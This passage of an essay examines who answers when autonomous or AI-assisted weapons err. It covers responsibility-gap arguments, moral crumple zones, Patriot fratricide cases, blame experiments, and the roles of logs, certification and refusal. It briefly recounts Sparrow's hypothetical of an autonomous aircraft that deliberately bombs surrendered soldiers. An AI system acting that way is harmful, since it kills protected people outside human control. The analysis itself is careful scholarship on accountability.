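A handler could do nothing to the robot after three o'clock either, but he might save the column. A handler who has trained with the machine for a year may know that it turns back at a certain battery level, covers only 800 metres of road and often mistakes one kind of friendly carrier for an enemy vehicle. With that information, the commander could reroute the column over its own radios. The handler would have helped most by warning earlier that the hills around the crossroads usually block the signal.

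A software designer cannot supply the one fact the robot lacks by encoding the purpose of the mission. The robot needs other evidence, such as an identification signal sent directly between vehicles, and a rule to hold fire when that evidence is missing or contradictory. The Tornado's silent transponder shows why a missing reply should not count as proof of an enemy.

Of the three approaches, the bounded order does the most to prevent this accident, because it works even if the handler is asleep and the identification signal fails. An army can also test it by cutting the link on a range, driving a friendly vehicle up the road and seeing whether the robot shoots. The right expiry depends on the job. A commander might reasonably let a gun keep firing at incoming drones above a power station after its link fails, if no friendly aircraft fly there, but refuse the same permission to a robot beside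 a road.

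## Who answers for an error made by operator and machine

If the robot at the crossroads destroys the friendly column, the operator, the commander and the maker each have an excuse. The operator had lost his link, the commander had given a valid order, and the machine worked as its maker had promised. The commander's excuse is the weakest, because he could have put a time limit on the permission to fire. Some philosophers think that with more advanced weapons every excuse would hold, so nobody could fairly be held responsible. The errors that investigators have documented are more ordinary ones, in which a person had the formal authority to decide, but a poor display or a short training course had left him unable to use it well.

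### Knowledge and control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, sets out the usual conditions for holding someone responsible. That person must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely and have other actions available. A NASA technician who loses a Mars vehicle in a hole during a sandstorm, when signals take 20 minutes to arrive, doesn't meet these conditions.

An operator at a working console may not meet them either. Poor design deprives her of knowledge when the screen shows the label "hostile" without the evidence for it, and of control when the time to object runs out before she can check the evidence. Poor training deprives her of knowledge when instructors never mention that labels can be wrong, and of control when her crew has drilled only one response and has no other ready. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect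 fully automated. Officials have still claimed "positive human control" over such weapons when this meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

Matthias treats the operating manual as the means by which a maker hands over control. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the result. If a candle burns down a house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. The same reasoning applies to training. Tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot mislabelled tracks, but the crews' courses did not cover this. Control over that fault was therefore never handed to the crews, and responsibility stayed with the people who knew of it and did not tell them.

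### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would take too many resources.

1. A person is responsible for an act only if she had enough knowledge and control.
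2. With an ordinary machine, the operator has them if the machine behaves as specified. If it doesn't, the maker answers.
3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither can predict a particular act. Matthias infers that for some acts nobody is responsible.
4. The programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the risk, or if the weapon's choice owed more to its own experience than to their code.
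5. A commander answers for a shell that lands off target, because he accepted that risk when he ordered the shot. But the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less he controls whom it kills.
6. Punishing the machine is impossible, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
7. A just war requires that someone can answer for each death. We owe our enemies that respect, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why.
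8. Using such weapons is therefore unethical.

The third premise does not fit every weapon that uses machine learning. A force can freeze the software before issuing it, so crews go to war with the version that testers approved. Sparrow himself wrote that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to long-range weapons that may go astray.

The fifth premise is also open to challenge, because a commander who cannot predict a weapon's act may still know the risk. If tests show that the weapon picks the wrong vehicle in three attacks out of a hundred, and he sends it down a road full of civilians, he has chosen to take that risk. Sparrow objects that this treats a "smart" weapon as merely an unreliable one. For software that matches patterns in an image, that treatment seems right.

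Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects the first premise for one kind of responsibility. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He caused a harm that drivers have a duty to guard against, so he owes the parents an explanation. By the same test, the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users of an autonomous vehicle may all have to answer for a crash. Kiener therefore finds an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. He accepts that this creates a practical difficulty, since if thirty people each truthfully explain a small part, the relatives may still not learn why the child died.

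Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This consent makes later punishment less unfair, but it means little unless the person can also restrict the weapon or refuse it.

Keeping a person in the loop does not settle who is responsible for an error. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into symbols for friend and foe. The pilot decides to fire, but if the symbol is wrong, it is unclear how far he is responsible. Anyone who approves targets from a decision-support system today is in the same position.

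### Five kinds of responsibility

People who demand that someone answer for a strike may want very different things.

| Kind | Who answers | What it requires | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | A person | A fault that the person had the knowledge and control to avoid | Condemnation, an apology |
| Military discipline | A member of the force | A neglected duty or a disobeyed order | A reprimand, loss of command, a court martial |
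| A commander's criminal liability | A commander | A crime by forces under his effective control, which he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Prosecution |
| State responsibility | A government | Conduct of a state body that breaches international law | Compensation, a formal apology |
| Manufacturer liability | A company | A defect, carelessness or missing warning that caused the harm | Damages |

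The rule on commanders comes from Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, and it fits machines badly. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) cautions that the leading authority is against arguing that a commander who knows what a system can do "should have known" what it would do. It adds that a system acting at machine speed may give a commander no warning before the harm. An honest mistake about a target is also usually not a war crime, whoever makes it.

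State responsibility is easier to establish. Under Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own. A government therefore cannot escape responsibility because software chose the target, although a victim still has to show that the attack broke the law. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a category of "war torts" that would make states answer for harm caused by autonomous weapons when no individual had criminal intent.

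After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the victims' families received money, but no person or company had to answer to them in court. The officers who reviewed the inquiry found that the captain had acted reasonably, and a US appeals court dismissed relatives' claims against the government and the companies that built Aegis. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

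Military writers usually put responsibility on the commander. The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* assigns all of it to the commander and proposes that companies lose contracts if they are slow to improve their products. The threat of losing a contract gives a company a reason to fix a bad display, but does not oblige it to explain the display to anyone the weapon has harmed.

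### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human in a highly automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

Her main examples are civilian. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a jammed valve let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and the reading that operators relied on misled them into shutting off emergency pumps. A presidential commission criticised the control room and the management, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", and headlines blamed human error.

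Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s that gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer took the blame. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the press took notice. Elish suggests that a crumple zone, in which the operator takes the blame for a system's failure, is more likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident.

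Her cases cannot show how common the pattern is, because she did not choose them at random and studied perceptions of blame more than court judgments. The idea also does not make every operator innocent. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had misidentified the pedestrian, the car's own automatic braking was switched off, and the safety driver had apparently been looking down. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts. She may have deserved some blame, but she did not deserve the company's share too.

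### The reprimand after the F-18 loss

The Patriot tactical director unintentionally caused an F-18 to be shot down when he ordered his launchers to ready. The Army's board of inquiry recommended that he receive a general officer reprimand, an administrative letter that can end a career, for not stopping the attack after launch.

Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and its commanders had encouraged them to trust the system.

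His objection to the reason the board gave is strong, because the board judged him on the part of the event he was least able to understand. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, so the director formally had control. But to use it, he had to realise quickly that his order had fired a missile, that the track was false and that a friendly aircraft was in danger.

A better criticism is of the order itself, since an officer who readies launchers ought to know what they will do. But that is only part of the explanation, because the standby procedure was less than two weeks old, and whoever introduced it had a duty to warn officers that readying a launcher could now fire it.

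The case only partly fits Elish's description, because the board also condemned the Army's rote drills. But a finding about "training" may not name anyone to reprimand, so an inquiry can describe a shared failure accurately and still punish only the last person in the chain. To avoid this, the inquiry would have to name the officials who approved the course and the procedure, and ask them what they knew.

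### Ramos's mistake in Afghanistan

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes an error that involved no autonomous weapon. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they engaged the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

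He uses the story to argue that people must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. He writes that software computes probabilities but cannot judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

The story doesn't support Ramos's case on accuracy. A trained leader with good information from several sources made the wrong decision, and Ramos accepts that software flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, which favours giving leaders better support. His claim that machines cannot judge intent may be right, but it needs other evidence, such as tests of people and software on the same street scenes. He is also too optimistic in suggesting that autonomous weapons may work in the sky because it is uncluttered, since the Patriot systems of 2003 operated in airspace with 41,000 friendly flights.

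The story supports him better on accountability. Ramos meant to open fire, whereas the Patriot director meant only to prepare. Ramos also had the authority to fire and could say which reports had persuaded him. He may not deserve much blame, because people he had reason to trust had misinformed him, but like Kiener's lorry driver, he owed an explanation and could give one.

A commander could say the same words about a robot he had sent ahead. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether a person can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring it. Ramos's declaration acknowledged a responsibility he already had. If a commander could not explain why the robot fired, the same declaration would be honourable but would tell the wounded much less.

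### One strike under four conditions

Suppose software analyzing drone video marks a truck as a rocket launcher. An operator approves a strike, and five civilians die. The truck was a well-drilling rig with its mast folded down. The maker knew from tests that the software confuses the two, and had told the army.

A good interface shows the operator a second view and the alternative label "drilling rig", and allows two minutes to decide. A poor one shows the label and one still image, allows 15 seconds, and requires a written reason only if the operator refuses. Good training covers this confusion and includes practice with planted errors, while poor training consists of half a day learning the menus.

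| Interface | Training | The operator's position | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | He could check the label and knew how | The operator, if he skipped the check |
| Good | Poor | He had the evidence but did not know what to look for | The training command, and the commander who put him on duty |
| Poor | Good | He knew the label might be wrong but could not check it | The officials who accepted the display, and the operator if he was free to refuse |
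| Poor | Poor | He neither knew of the risk nor could check | The officials who put the system into service, and the commander who relied on it |

Even with good training and a well-designed machine, an operator may check carefully and still misread the scene because of dust or a bad viewing angle. He should then explain the error, but he doesn't deserve blame for it.

An operator with good training and a poor interface is in the most awkward position. He knows enough to doubt the machine's label but cannot resolve the doubt, so his only responsible choice is to refuse to act on it. If his commander punishes refusals, the training has made him more to blame for the error without helping him avoid it. An army that responds to every complaint about a display with more training may put many operators in this position.

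If the maker had hidden its test results, it would carry much of the blame in all four cases. If the strike broke international law, the state is responsible in all four. Probably nobody has committed a crime, because nobody meant to kill civilians. A simple log would contain the same entry in each case, "target approved by operator".

### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that the public will tend to hold the operator responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) reported four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team whose lending work had gone wrong, for example by discriminating against applicants. The story did not reveal which member had caused the error. Participants gave a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI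 than when it was another person, even when they had to imagine being that human. This seems to be because they saw the AI as less free to act on its own.

Naming the developer may shift some of this blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that average blame for the human fell from 49.7 to 36.4 when the developer was included, while ratings of the AI did not change significantly. The evidence is thin because the fall only just reached statistical significance, and a direct test found no reliable difference between the change for the human and the change for the AI. Still, an inquiry that asks only about the crew is likely to attribute the error mostly to them.

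Studies of car crashes conflict on whether people blame the machine more or less than the human. For one experiment in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), 973 Americans read about crashes in cars driven by a human, a machine or both. They rated the blame due to the human and to either the car, its manufacturer or its programmer. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, notes that one study found less blame for the automated member of a driving pair when both had erred, while another found more blame for automated drivers than for human ones. The direction seems to depend on whether people are dividing blame within a team, which is closer to the case of an operator and his weapon, or comparing two separate drivers.

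An AI's ability to explain itself may not change how people react to it. In the medical scenarios of *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), this ability made no difference to people's attitudes towards the AI, although its developer received more blame when a patient died. An explanation on a targeting screen can still matter to a fair inquiry, because it affects what the operator could have known.

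None of these participants judged a weapon, a commander or an order. Researchers could adapt the driving design by describing the drilling-rig strike and asking soldiers and civilians to rate the operator, the commander and the maker under each of the four conditions. If people blamed the operator equally in all four, armies would have good reason to keep early public reactions from influencing disciplinary decisions.

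### Logs, certificates and the power to refuse

A useful log would let an investigator tell the four cases apart. It would record what the screen showed and for how long, the software version, who had set its thresholds, any order about how many targets to approve, and which data were used to train the software. The legal scholar Laurie Blank, whom Responsible Statecraft cites, points out that a classification error can enter a system years before a strike. Marijan wrote *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* after a US strike on a girls' school in southern Iran killed at least 157 people. She fears that human review will become a procedure without reflection. Only such records could show whether the reviewers of a strike like that one had a real chance to stop it.

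Australian defence policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each function that uses AI and does not let anyone transfer accountability to a technology. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes adding a register that lists each drone in a swarm under the system directing it. Investigators could then trace an attack to a commander even after the drone had destroyed itself. The register would show who had authority, but not whether that person understood the system.

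Recorded reasons help establish who answers for an error, if the operator has to give them for approving as well as for refusing. At 30 seconds each, writing reasons for 60 recommendations takes half an hour of a shift, and tired operators will start pasting the same sentence. A force could ask for reasons in every case near civilians and in a random sample of the rest, and have another officer read them the same week.

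Certification can protect the institution more than the crew. Patriot crews were certified before the 2003 war, but according to Hawley they had mainly shown that they could carry out set drills. After an accident, such a certificate makes it look as if the army did its part and the crew failed. Elish describes a similar problem in aviation, where an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, and no certificate covers how the two perform together. A better certificate would cover a particular crew using a particular version of the software. The crew would have to catch planted errors to earn it, and it would expire after a major update. The officer who signed it would have to answer if the crew was not ready.

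Anyone who is to be responsible also needs the power to refuse. An operator must be able to reject a recommendation without a penalty, and a commander must be able to turn off an automatic mode or send a system back. For example, *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes a keyed switch on Aegis ships that disables the missile launchers, and a strong expectation that the commanding officer makes any decision to fire. Refusal also requires an alternative, because a captain whose only defence is the automatic mode can hardly turn it off under attack.

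### When accuracy and accountability conflict

Montgomery, a US Navy commander, opens her paper with a fictional attack on a destroyer. The captain has kept a person in the loop for a peacetime mission, and supersonic missiles arrive less than five seconds after the crew is called to battle stations. The captain is clearly in command, but the ship is lost. She argues that policy overestimates human judgement when it makes commanders the safeguard against an uncertain machine.

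The conflict can also arise without time pressure, because an operator who checks software that does the task better than he does tends to add errors. Keeping him gives investigators someone to question, but that is a weak reason to keep him if his main role is to take the blame.

Deptula argues in *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* that well-designed autonomous weapons can make the use of force more ethical when experienced operators use them. Bo disputes that such weapons will be far more accurate than people and that gaps in accountability are unavoidable. If Deptula is right about a particular weapon, the commander who decides where it may fire by itself should be responsible. Deveraux (2026) similarly urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement, not by what an operator can do after switching the weapon on. The commander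 would then answer for accepting a known error rate in a particular place, but could do so honestly only if testers had measured that rate under similar conditions, including enemy attempts to deceive the software.

Stricter blame for operators can also make decisions worse. If the army punishes operators both for wrongly overruling the machine and for wrongly following it, following it is still safer for their careers, even when they have good reason to doubt it, because they can cite its recommendation in their defense. They will also be less willing to report near misses, which the army needs to know about to correct the software. The army could protect operators who promptly report honest mistakes, and require the officers who chose the system, certified the crew and set the limits to explain those choices.
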